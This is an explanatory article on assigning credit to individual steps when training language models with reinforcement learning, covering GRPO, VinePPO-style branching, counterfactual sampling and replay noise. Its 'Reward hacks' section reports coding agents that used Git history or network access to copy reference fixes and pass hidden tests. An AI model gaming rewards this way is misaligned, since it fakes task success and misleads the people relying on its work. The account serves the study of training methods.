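# Branching rollouts from a shared prefix to assign credit in language model training

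## Rewards, rollouts and the credit problem

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes an answer, which a program or a judge scores, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a task has a checkable result, such as a number or a passing test suite, the model usually receives a single score at the end for everything it wrote. The credit assignment problem is working out how much of that score each step deserves.

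Branching is one way to assign credit to individual steps. The software goes back to a point partway through an attempt, has the model continue from exactly that text several times, and compares the results. A step earns credit if attempts that continue from just after it succeed more often than attempts that continue from just before it, and blame if they succeed less often.

Assigning credit gets harder as responses get longer, because a single right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, whatever the length of the response. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, puts an answer to a school-level maths problem at about 500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and an answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents, which use tools over many rounds, take from 10 to over 100 turns and routinely exceed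 100,000 tokens.

### A rollout as a chain of choices

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy* that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a chain of decisions. The state sₜ at step t is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus every token generated so far. The action aₜ is the next token. Adding that token to the end of the prefix gives the new state, so the current state and action completely determine the next state. The reward is zero at every intermediate step, and the whole reward R arrives when the model stops writing.

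For an agent, the natural unit of action is larger than a token. Zhang treats a whole turn as the action, and the tool's reply then joins the prefix. The state now includes more than the text, such as a file system or a web page, and the same command may get a different reply the next time. A *decision point* is any token or turn where the policy could have continued differently.

How does a reward at the end change the probability of a token near the start? The usual method is the policy gradient. The software samples some rollouts. For each token in them it computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more probable after its prefix. It multiplies this direction by a number expressing how well the choice turned out, adds up the results, and takes a small step. As a formula:

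∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

θ stands for the weights, J(θ) for the expected reward, π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability of token aₜ after prefix sₜ, and E for an average over rollouts. The term ∇ log π is the direction and A is the multiplier. A positive A makes the token more likely after that prefix, and a negative A makes it less likely. Real training systems also limit the size of each update and often penalize drifting too far from the starting model, but the credit problem is how to choose the value of A.

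### Value and advantage

Three definitions fix what that number ought to be. The *value* V(s) of a prefix is the expected final reward when the current policy continues from it. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected final reward when the next action is a and the policy continues after that. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the probability of success from that point, and A is the change that one action makes to that probability. Both depend on the policy, so a prefix may contain the first half of a correct proof and still have a low value because the model can rarely finish it.

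In pure text, an action leads to exactly one new prefix, so Q(s, a) is the value of that prefix, and the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. Sampling from prefixes is therefore a natural way to measure credit.

V is unknown, so an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) objects that this network is typically about as large as the policy, which takes more memory and computation, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token because usually only the last token gets a score. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a now widely used alternative that drops the second network and compares each rollout with others from the same prompt.

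### Four rollouts under GRPO

Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210, and the policy produces these four attempts.

| Rollout | What the model wrote | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs the numbers into ten 21s and answers 210 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Pairs the numbers into ten 21s, multiplies wrongly and answers 201 | 0 | −0.5 |
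| 3 | Adds the numbers one by one, leaves out 15 and answers 195 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Adds the numbers one by one, leaves out 7, later adds 7 too much and answers 210 | 1 | +0.5 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives +0.5 for the successes and −0.5 for the failures, and every token in a rollout receives that value as its credit. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of GRPO. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here, so the credits become +1 and −1. This scaling doesn't change how credit is distributed within a rollout. Giving every token in a rollout the same credit, computed from the final reward, is called *broadcast credit*.

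The table shows the oddities of uniform credit. In rollout 1, the line break before the answer gets +0.5, the same as the idea of pairing the numbers, which solved the problem. In rollout 2, the same idea gets −0.5 because of a multiplication error. In rollout 4, the model gets +0.5 for leaving out a number, because a second mistake happened to cancel the first. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe a solution that is sound until a mistake at the end, and Jung and colleagues note that uniform credit can also reinforce mistakes in successful attempts. The problem is worse in long agent runs. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

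If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every credit is zero and the group produces no update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods use, because a completion's credit is calculated only by comparison with the others in its group. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 samples per question.

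Suppose, using invented but plausible values for rollout 2, that the policy solves the problem 50% of the time from the prompt, 90% of the time once it has paired the numbers, and never after it has written 201. Then the opening pleasantries have an advantage of 0, the pairing step has +0.4, and the slip has −0.9. These add up to −0.5, the credit GRPO gave to every token.

The match arises because each advantage in pure text is the difference between two neighbouring values. When the advantages are added along a rollout, the middle terms cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value of the prompt, which the group mean estimates. Broadcast credit therefore gives every token the total for the whole attempt, while finer methods try to split that total among the steps. The split should usually be uneven. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages step by step on a set of competition mathematics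 problems and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

Scaling aside, broadcast credit still pushes the policy in the right direction on average. In the earlier example, the line break gets +0.5 nearly every time it follows a good prefix, but a space in the same place would have got +0.5 too. Over enough visits to that prefix, the pushes towards the two options cancel, leaving only the difference that each option makes to the reward. But broadcast credit adds a lot of noise, because a policy hardly ever writes the same 5,000-token prefix twice, so the cancelling has to happen across many different prefixes and many updates.

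Sharing the final reward across a whole rollout is often good enough in practice, and any case for finer credit has to account for that. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent this way, using GRPO on about 6,000 bug-fixing tasks. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, rose from 41.8% to 56.4%.

### Reward hacks

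The reward in these formulas is the number the training software computes. It is called a *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the designers want, such as a correct repair. A *reward hack* is behaviour that earns the proxy reward without doing the intended task.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is strict. When all stochastic policies are possible, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward provides no training signal. Designers can make hacks rarer or harder to find, but they can't count on an imperfect proxy being safe under every policy.

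Coding agents supply the clearest examples. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the standard set-up. The designers take an old snapshot of a public code repository, give the agent a description of a bug, and score its work with hidden tests that fail on the snapshot and pass once the bug is fixed. If they prepare the repository carelessly, it still contains the later history, including the fix.

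He and colleagues found that some agents exploited this during training. Some used Git, which stores a repository's past states, to find the commit holding the reference solution. Others fetched the original source code over the network. Their patches could pass the tests without the agents working out anything about the bug. The researchers responded by disabling Git commands, hiding the folder where Git keeps its history, and blocking general network access.

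Training can make such a trick routine. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a run with the Git history left in place, in which the share of rollouts that included a Git command reaching past the snapshot rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The command added 0.30 to mean reward. This is one run of one model, but *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, also lists leaked fixes as a recurring failure in repository repair.

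The policy gradient does not distinguish a hack from a solution. A rollout that copies the reference fix earns a reward of 1, and under broadcast credit every token in it gets the same weight in the update, including the Git command, the copied patch, and any honest reading of the bug report that came before them.

### Resets and vines

The idea of returning to an intermediate state came from work on much simpler learners. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) built conservative policy iteration on the assumption that the learner can restart from states the designer chooses. They contrasted this with "irreversible" experience, in which an agent follows a single path and can't return to an earlier state.

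They were motivated more by exploration than by credit assignment. One of their examples has 50 states in a row, and two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Starting some attempts closer to the goal avoids this wait.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used *resets* (returns to an earlier state to sample again from there) to get better estimates of advantage. Its algorithm, TRPO, had two ways of collecting data. The "single path" version ran ordinary rollouts from start to finish. The "vine" version ran some rollouts as a trunk, picked a subset of the states along them, tried several actions from each of those states, and followed every action with a short rollout. The name comes from likening the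 trunk rollouts to the stems of vines and the short rollouts to offshoots. The offshoots from a given state reused the same random numbers to minimize differences in luck between the actions being compared.

For the same number of samples, the vine version gave much better estimates of the advantages, but it needed far more calls to the simulator and a simulator that could return to an arbitrary state. Better estimates did not reliably produce better players. On seven Atari games, with one run per game, the vine version scored well ahead on two (34.2 against 10.8 on Breakout, and about 7,700 against 2,000 on Q\*bert), tied on one and fell behind on the other four. The authors warned that single runs vary a good deal, so little else follows from these scores.

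Few environments could be reset to an intermediate state. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a standard software library for reinforcement learning, allows a reset only to the initial state. With a language model, returning to the middle of a text only requires feeding the prefix back in, and VinePPO relies on this. An agent's environment is harder to reset, because feeding the agent's transcript back in does not undo its edits to a file.

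Text sampled from a restored prefix to the end of the attempt is a *continuation*, and continuations that differ only after a shared prefix are *siblings*. Comparing siblings gives *branch credit*, which raises two questions. The first is whether branch credit is causally cleaner than broadcast credit, so that a higher success rate after a step means the step caused the success. The second is what behavior it reinforces. A Git command that uncovers the reference fix raises the expected reward just as pairing the numbers did in rollout 1, so a method that is good at identifying decisive steps may well credit that command too.

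## What a comparison of branches measures

A comparison of branches measures a causal effect, provided the software returns to the same state and controls which step runs there. Broadcast credit also carries causal information, because the policy picks its steps at random. Averaged over enough rollouts, both kinds of credit push the policy in the same direction, and the main benefit of branching is a less noisy estimate of that direction.

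### The branch contrast

Zhang gives a definition that covers every kind of branching. Take one step of a rollout, which may be a token, a line of reasoning or a tool call, and label it a. Choose a reference step a′ to compare it with, drawing it from some stated distribution. Restore the state z as it was just before the step, and run each of the two steps from there. The *branch contrast* is the expected difference in reward:

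Δ = E [ R(a from z) − R(a′ from z) ]

The average is over the draws of a′ and all later randomness. A declared protocol fixes the rest: which policy generates the continuations, how long they may run, which verifier scores them, and how the random draws in one branch relate to those in the other.

The measured value of a step depends on the reference, the continuation policy and the verifier. Suppose a coding agent decides to write a test before editing the code. If the current policy finishes the job, the test might raise the success rate from 40% to 60%. If a much stronger model finishes it, both branches might succeed every time, and the same step would be worth nothing. A statement such as "this step was worth +0.2" is therefore incomplete without all three.

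Zhang's Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of this contrast. The software must restore the same effective state before each branch, including anything that affects the outcome but doesn't appear in the transcript. Both steps must be possible in that state, and each must have the same meaning when the software inserts it as when the policy writes it. Both branches must then follow the declared protocol.

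Comparing branches works like a randomized trial. In ordinary logs, whatever led an agent to take a step may also affect whether it succeeds. A coding agent that reruns the test suite five times usually does so because something is broken, so rerunning tests is correlated with failure even if it doesn't cause it. With branching, the experimenter assigns the step and both branches start from the same broken code, so an average difference between them has to come from the step.

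Zhang requires two further conditions for drawing a causal conclusion from logs alone. The choice of step among attempts in the same state must be unrelated to how well each option would have turned out, and every option must have had some chance of being chosen. Zhang ranks evidence that meets these conditions below a comparison made by restoring the state, but above continuations simulated by a learned model and scores that only predict success.

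When the policy generates a fresh rollout, a random number generator picks each token given the prefix, using no information about how the rollout will end. Each token is therefore a small randomized experiment, even under broadcast credit, where every token in a rollout receives the same credit. However, most of these experiments include only one rollout, because long prefixes rarely recur.

### Three questions called counterfactual

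The word "counterfactual" covers three questions about a step. An example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. A search agent has to name the city where the founder of Cedar Museum was born. One passage identifies the founder as Mara Lin, and another gives Lin's birthplace as Bellhaven. Suppose the agent has read the first passage and now searches for "Mara Lin".

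Comparing branches can measure the advantage A(s, a), which is the difference between the expected reward after a step and the policy's average reward from the prefix before it. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate it by sampling K continuations from just after the step and K from just before it, then subtracting the second group's average reward from the first's. They don't need to sample comparison steps separately, since every continuation from the earlier prefix begins with a step sampled from the policy.

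A step's advantage depends on how often the policy already takes that step. Suppose a search leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the other options do so 20% of the time, and the policy already searches 90% of the time. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the search has an advantage of only +0.06. If the policy learned to search every time, the advantage would fall to zero, even though skipping the search would still reduce the success rate from 80% to 20%.

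The same search is worth +0.6 when compared with a single alternative that succeeds 20% of the time. Meng and colleagues train their agent on such comparisons. They restore the tools to their earlier state, run the chosen action and one alternative, and let the same frozen policy finish both branches. They write the chosen action as do(a), the standard notation for an action that someone carries out rather than merely observes.

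The alternative that an action is compared with must depend only on the prefix. Meng and colleagues prove that an alternative chosen this way leaves the expected gradient unchanged, while one that depends on the chosen action adds an error term that can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between X, which succeeds 60% of the time, and Y, which succeeds 40% of the time. A helper model sees the choice and proposes an alternative that succeeds 90% of the time if the policy chose X, or 10% of the time if it chose Y. X then gets 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and Y gets 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so training moves the policy towards Y, the worse option.

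Even the innocent-looking rule "try something different from what the policy did" depends on the chosen action. If the software keeps redrawing from the policy until it gets a different step, the expected credit is

A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

The sign is right, but a step that the policy takes 90% of the time gets ten times its advantage. In the search example, the step gets +0.6 instead of +0.06.

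**Would this very attempt have gone differently?** Answering this question requires keeping the random noise of the original attempt and changing only the step. In causal inference, Judea Pearl distinguishes observing an association, intervening on a system, and asking what would have happened in a case that has already occurred. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies this hierarchy to text. An intervention produces fresh samples from the changed system, while a strict counterfactual reuses the random noise behind the text that the model actually wrote. The comparisons with the policy's average and with one alternative are interventions, so only this question is counterfactual in Pearl's strict sense.

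*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between sampling afresh and reusing the original random draws. In its example, a model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest afresh, the model may thank the user for asking and ask for theirs. If they reuse the original random draws, the model adds that purple is the colour of lavender, in a sentence with the same structure as the original.

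To hold the luck fixed, the sampler must separate it from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max method draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it, and the random numbers are the only source of luck. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every position and reuse it after the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer random numbers that could plausibly have produced a finished text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded numbers to generate altered versions of student writing.

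Ordinary branching can't show whether a different step would have changed the outcome under the same random draws. Suppose two steps each lead to success half the time, so their contrast is zero. They might succeed on exactly the same draws, so that the choice between them never matters, or on opposite draws, so that the choice decides every attempt. Ordinary branching uses fresh draws for each branch, so its results look the same in both cases.

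The model's token probabilities don't determine the counterfactual either. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different samplers can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. The choice of sampler is therefore a convention. Gumbel-max is a reasonable one, and they favour it partly because it is stable, meaning that another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen relative to the original's.

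The policy gradient depends only on the average difference between branches, which is the same whether the branches share random numbers or use fresh draws. Sharing them, as TRPO's vine version did, can make the estimate of that average less noisy. Both Zhang and Meng et al. allow this, provided each branch on its own keeps its proper distribution.

### Why broadcast credit is unbiased

Suppose a policy makes three yes/no choices, each at even odds, and then finishes its answer. Only the second choice matters. A yes there leads to success 90% of the time and a no 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 50%, so with a large group and no scaling, GRPO gives every step +0.5 in a successful attempt and −0.5 in a failed one.

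Step 3 is irrelevant, so its true advantage is zero. But after a yes at step 2, nine attempts in ten succeed, and the credit for step 3 averages 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4. This average is the same whether step 3 was a yes or a no, and the policy can't make both more likely. The pushes towards yes and no are equally strong and equally frequent, so they cancel.

The pushes also cancel when the odds are uneven. If the policy outputs yes 80% of the time, it gets four times as many pushes towards yes as towards no, but each push towards yes is a quarter as strong because ∇ log π is smaller for an option that is already likely.

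The general argument takes two lines. Broadcast credit is R − V(start), where the group mean stands in for the value of the prompt. Given a prefix s and an action a, the average of R is Q(s, a), so the average credit is

Q(s, a) − V(start) = A(s, a) + [ V(s) − V(start) ]

The term in brackets measures how well the attempt was already going. It depends on the prefix but not on the action. To find its effect on the expected update, multiply it by ∇ log π(a | s) and average over the actions the policy might take. The bracket comes out as a common factor, multiplied by

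Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. This leaves only A(s, a), the credit that the policy gradient requires. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gives this proof for GRPO with large groups.

Branch credit also averages to A(s, a), but without the bracketed term. In plain policy gradient, switching from broadcasting to branching therefore only reduces noise, because the expected update was already unbiased.

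V(s) − V(start) and any reward the agent has already collected are both fixed before the agent acts at s, so neither changes the expected gradient. This follows from the lemma that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses to justify baselines. The paper nevertheless calls the sum of these two quantities a bias that makes GRPO unsuitable for tasks with many turns.

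Broadcasting is biased when the credits are used to find out which turns in a transcript mattered. It misleads the reader by giving an irrelevant step +0.4 merely for coming after a good one. Branch credit is the better diagnostic tool, even where the two methods would eventually train the same policy.

Pang and Wang also found in an experiment that a reward on the final answer alone shaped how a model reasoned. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that make a small string function return a given output. On puzzles like those in training, the trained model worked backwards from the output in about 85% of its answers and guessed by brute force in the rest. Cutting the length limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 made working backwards more common on harder puzzles, as their theory predicted. These results support the cancellation argument only loosely, because broadcast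 credit would reinforce a strategy used throughout an answer even if it could not separate the contributions of individual steps.

### How much noise branching removes

Broadcast credit gives every step the total for the whole attempt, so each step's credit includes the advantages of all the other steps. The advantages of later steps average out to zero, and those of earlier steps make up the bracket. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the contributions from other tokens "aliased credit" and argues that in long answers they can vary far more than the token's own contribution.

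Branching replaces this noise with sampling error. If a prefix leads to success with probability p, the average result of K continuations has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. Branch credit subtracts one such average from another, so their variances add. The table gives each method's average squared error against the true advantage in the three-step task.

| Step | True advantage | Average broadcast credit | Error, broadcasting | Error, branching, K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 9 |
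|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| Step 2, yes | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Step 3, after a yes at step 2 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.020 |

For step 1, branching with a single continuation on each side has twice the variance of broadcasting. It compares one coin flip with another, while GRPO compares one coin flip with the average of a large group, which varies very little. With K continuations on each side, branching has a variance of 0.5/K at this step, compared with 0.25 for broadcasting. Two continuations on each side therefore match broadcasting, and nine reduce the variance to 0.056.

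Step 2 is the only step that matters, and broadcasting assigns its credit fairly well. Branching needs at least four continuations on each side to do better than that. For step 3, one continuation is enough because the outcome is nearly settled by then, and branching also removes the stray +0.4. Branching therefore helps most with steps after the decisive one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found some of the same pattern in real solutions. Their value estimates became more accurate later in a solution, which they attribute to the model becoming more predictable. The accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter model rose as they increased K from 1 to 3 to 9 (their default), though they report that small values of K also worked well.

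Scoring all three steps at K = 9 takes 36 continuations, nine from each of four prefixes. The same computation could have produced more full rollouts, which would also have reduced the noise by averaging.

### Scaling, small groups and clipping

Practical training systems depart from plain policy gradient in several ways, and some of these disturb the cancellation.

Pang and Wang show that, for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, the original GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards multiplies the whole gradient for a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so very hard and very easy prompts get extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses this factor as the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so training in effect maximizes the average of that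 function instead of the average success rate. The cancellation still holds because the factor is the same for every step.

Each rollout's own reward is part of the mean it is compared with. Without scaling, this multiplies the expected credit by 1 − 1/G for a group of G rollouts, a reduction of a quarter at G = 4 and under 2% at G = 64. The reduction applies equally to every step, so it has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

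Many trainers also discard groups in which every rollout got the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that credits in the remaining groups misstate the true advantages, and that dividing by the spread rescales the credits but doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, groups have four rollouts, and credits aren't divided by the spread, then correct answers in the remaining groups get an average credit of about +0.68 instead of their true advantage of +0.9, and wrong answers get about −0.28 instead of −0.1.

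These errors mostly affect how much weight each prompt gets. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group with both correct and wrong rollouts is proportional to the average direction of the correct ones minus the average direction of the wrong ones. In expectation, that difference points along the true gradient for the prompt, whatever the group size.

With graded rewards, the direction can also be wrong. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that the remaining discrepancy is of order 1/G, where G is the group size, so it shrinks as groups grow. But a larger group doesn't always help. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models that forecast random events, where the spread of scores in a group depends on whether the event happened. Dividing by that spread weights the two outcomes unequally and makes the forecasts overconfident. Without the division, the expected credit stays proportional to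 the true advantage.

Dividing each rollout's update by its length, as the original GRPO also does, breaks the cancellation more directly. The proof requires the multiplier to depend only on the prefix, but the final length depends on tokens the model has yet to write, and the current choice can affect it. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both the length division and the spread division.

Clipping is harder to analyse. Training software often takes several small steps on the same batch of rollouts, and it tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. *BAPO* (2025) shows that a token with positive credit stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with negative credit stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε, where ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Whether a token contributes therefore depends partly on the sign of its credit, and under broadcasting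 that sign often comes from other steps.

In the three-step task, the pushes towards yes and no at step 3 cancel only if all of them count. Once the probability of yes has risen past its limit, clipping removes further positive pushes towards yes but keeps those towards no. This may introduce a small bias, but it may also undo some of the damage from a noisy batch, so clipping doesn't clearly count for or against broadcast credit. On the first small step every ratio should equal 1, and the pushes should cancel exactly. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that even this can fail, because the program that generates rollouts and the one that trains on them may compute slightly different probabilities. Some tokens then start outside the limits, and the software clips them before any learning.

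More accurate credit assignment can't fix every distortion that clipping causes. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that ratio clipping is biased against low-probability tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0013 gives a ratio of 1.3, which is over the usual limit, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a ratio of only 1.2. A rare but decisive step can therefore hit the limit almost at once, even if the branches have measured its advantage accurately.

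## Restoring the prefix exactly

Branches have to start from the same state. For a model writing plain text, that state is the prefix and the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computed while processing the prefix. For an agent, it also includes files, running programs, databases and web sessions. Software can feed the prefix back into the model, resume the model's stored internal state, or restore the environment from a saved copy. Zhang warns against treating these as equivalent, because re-feeding the text doesn't recover the exact internal state, and resuming the internal state doesn't restore the environment.

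### Re-feeding the text or resuming the cache

When a language model processes a token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which let it use information from that token when it processes later ones. The serving software stores these in the *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Over a 500-token answer, the model builds most of this cache one token at a time.

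When VinePPO or a similar method feeds a prefix back in, the model rebuilds the cache by processing many tokens at once. In exact arithmetic the rebuilt cache would be identical to the original, but computers round, and the rounded sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. On a GPU, the order of addition depends on how many tokens are processed together and which other requests share the batch. A re-fed prefix therefore gives slightly different probabilities for the next token.

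This usually makes no visible difference. But when two tokens are about equally likely, a tiny shift can change which one the sampler picks, and the rest of the continuation then differs.

### How often re-feeding changes the credit

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a GRPO-trained model from the same family, and Phi-4-mini, which has a different architecture.

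For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions. Matteson then looked for low-margin tokens, where the most likely token was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. At each one, the software ran K continuations from the token the model had written and K from the best alternative. The credit was the difference between the two success rates.

The software ran every comparison three times. The *exact pass* resumed from the cache that the original rollout had left in memory. The *repeat pass* sent the same requests again with the cache still in place. The *re-feed pass* emptied the cache and fed the text back in. All three used the same random seeds, so without rounding differences their results would have been identical. The repeat pass measures *replay noise*, the differences between re-runs from the same prefix that should be identical, and serves as the baseline for judging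 re-feeding.

The table shows how often each later pass differed from the exact pass in whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero. It counts only eligible tokens, meaning those with non-zero credit in at least one pass.

| Configuration | Disagreement, re-feed | Disagreement, repeat | Critical-token overlap, re-feed | Critical-token overlap, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
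| Same model, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Same model, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Same model, always taking the likeliest token, K = 1 | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GRPO-trained model, K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4, batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the standard software, re-feeding changed the credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than an exact repeat did. The choice of eligible tokens inflates this gap somewhat, because a token can qualify based on the re-feed pass alone. Counting only tokens with non-zero credit in the exact pass narrows the gap to between 7 and 21 points.

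Exact repeats still gave different results on 9 to 23% of eligible tokens, so a single measurement at a low-margin token is unreliable even when the software resumes the original cache.

Most changes were between zero and non-zero credit. With K = 4, credit moves in steps of 0.25, so one continuation that ends differently can turn a credit of 0 into +0.25. Credit switched between positive and negative for 0.5 to 6.2% of eligible tokens under re-feeding and 0 to 5.9% under exact repeats. The errors roughly cancelled, averaging −0.011 in the main configuration (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006).

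The overlap columns concern methods that look for "critical tokens", those with large positive or negative credit, and then train on or analyse them. Matteson imitated these methods by selecting every token whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value. Overlap is the number of tokens selected in both passes divided by the number selected in either. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 under re-feeding, compared with 0.63 to 0.96 for an exact repeat. Every disagreement involved a credit within one step of the threshold. A larger K makes the steps smaller, and at K = 16 the sets mostly matched.

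Matteson reran only one configuration with batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025. These low-level routines add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With them, all three passes gave identical credits at all 395 tokens tested, 106 of which were eligible (last row of the table), so rounding explains the whole effect in that configuration.

Batch-invariant kernels can be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that making just one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable cut throughput by 56%. A newer system, *CoRun* (2026), instead gets repeatable output by controlling the shape of each computation, and reports throughput 15 to 324% higher than batch-invariant inference.

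### What replay noise harms

Replay noise does little harm to training methods that average credit over many tokens and rollouts. Matteson reused the same random seeds to isolate the effect of rounding. A training run normally draws fresh random numbers for each continuation, so its estimates already vary between runs. When rounding changes a sampled token, the effect is much like drawing another fresh continuation. This doesn't change the expected policy gradient as long as re-feeding doesn't shift credits in one direction, and Matteson found no clear sign that it does.

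Claims about individual tokens are much more likely to be wrong if the prefix is not restored exactly. Examples are lists of critical tokens, a diagnosis that one word made a proof fail, and claims about whether a particular rollout would have gone differently with the same random draws.

The study did not repeat the re-feed pass, so it can't show how consistent re-feeding is. It also covers only one kind of problem and one version of one serving program. Matteson develops a tool for saving exact model states and so has an interest in the result, but recommends batch-invariant kernels, which someone else developed, as the first choice. Some researchers may already be resuming from the cache without knowing it, because serving software can detect a re-fed prefix and reuse values still in memory.

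### The hidden coin

Zhang's Proposition 2 shows that a log of an agent's text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt, so missing state can cause worse problems than noise.

In the proof, a coin flip connects each attempt to either an old database or a new one. The agent sees which one it got and writes its query in the matching syntax. The log leaves out the database's version, so the text before the query is always the same. Half the logged attempts use the old syntax, half use the new, and all of them succeed.

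How much better is the new syntax than the old? Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

- The new syntax works on both databases, but the old syntax works only on the old one. Switching from old to new syntax changes nothing on the old database and turns failure into success on the new one. The average credit is +1/2.
- The old syntax works on both databases, but the new syntax works only on the new one. Switching turns success into failure on the old database and changes nothing on the new one. The average credit is −1/2.

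More logged data would not distinguish these worlds, because it would only repeat the same two successful combinations and never include a mismatched query.

The argument holds only if the agent knows something that the log omits. If the log held everything the policy saw, the policy's random choices couldn't depend on the coin. Some attempts would then send the new syntax to the old database, or the old syntax to the new one, and their failures would show which world this was. The proposition is therefore a bigger problem for old logs with shortened tool outputs or missing screenshots than for fresh rollouts that record the policy's full input.

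Branching can settle the question because the software can try both syntaxes on the same database, but only if it restores the connection along with the text. If it restores only the text, the second branch may reach the other database, and the comparison will mix the effect of the syntax with the effect of the database.

### Saving an agent's machine

Agents usually run their commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer. Methods for restoring a sandbox differ mainly in which parts of its state they don't restore.

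| Method | What it restores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes saved with Git | Edits to files in the repository | Installed packages, other files, running programs |
| Disk snapshot | All files in the sandbox | The memory of running programs |
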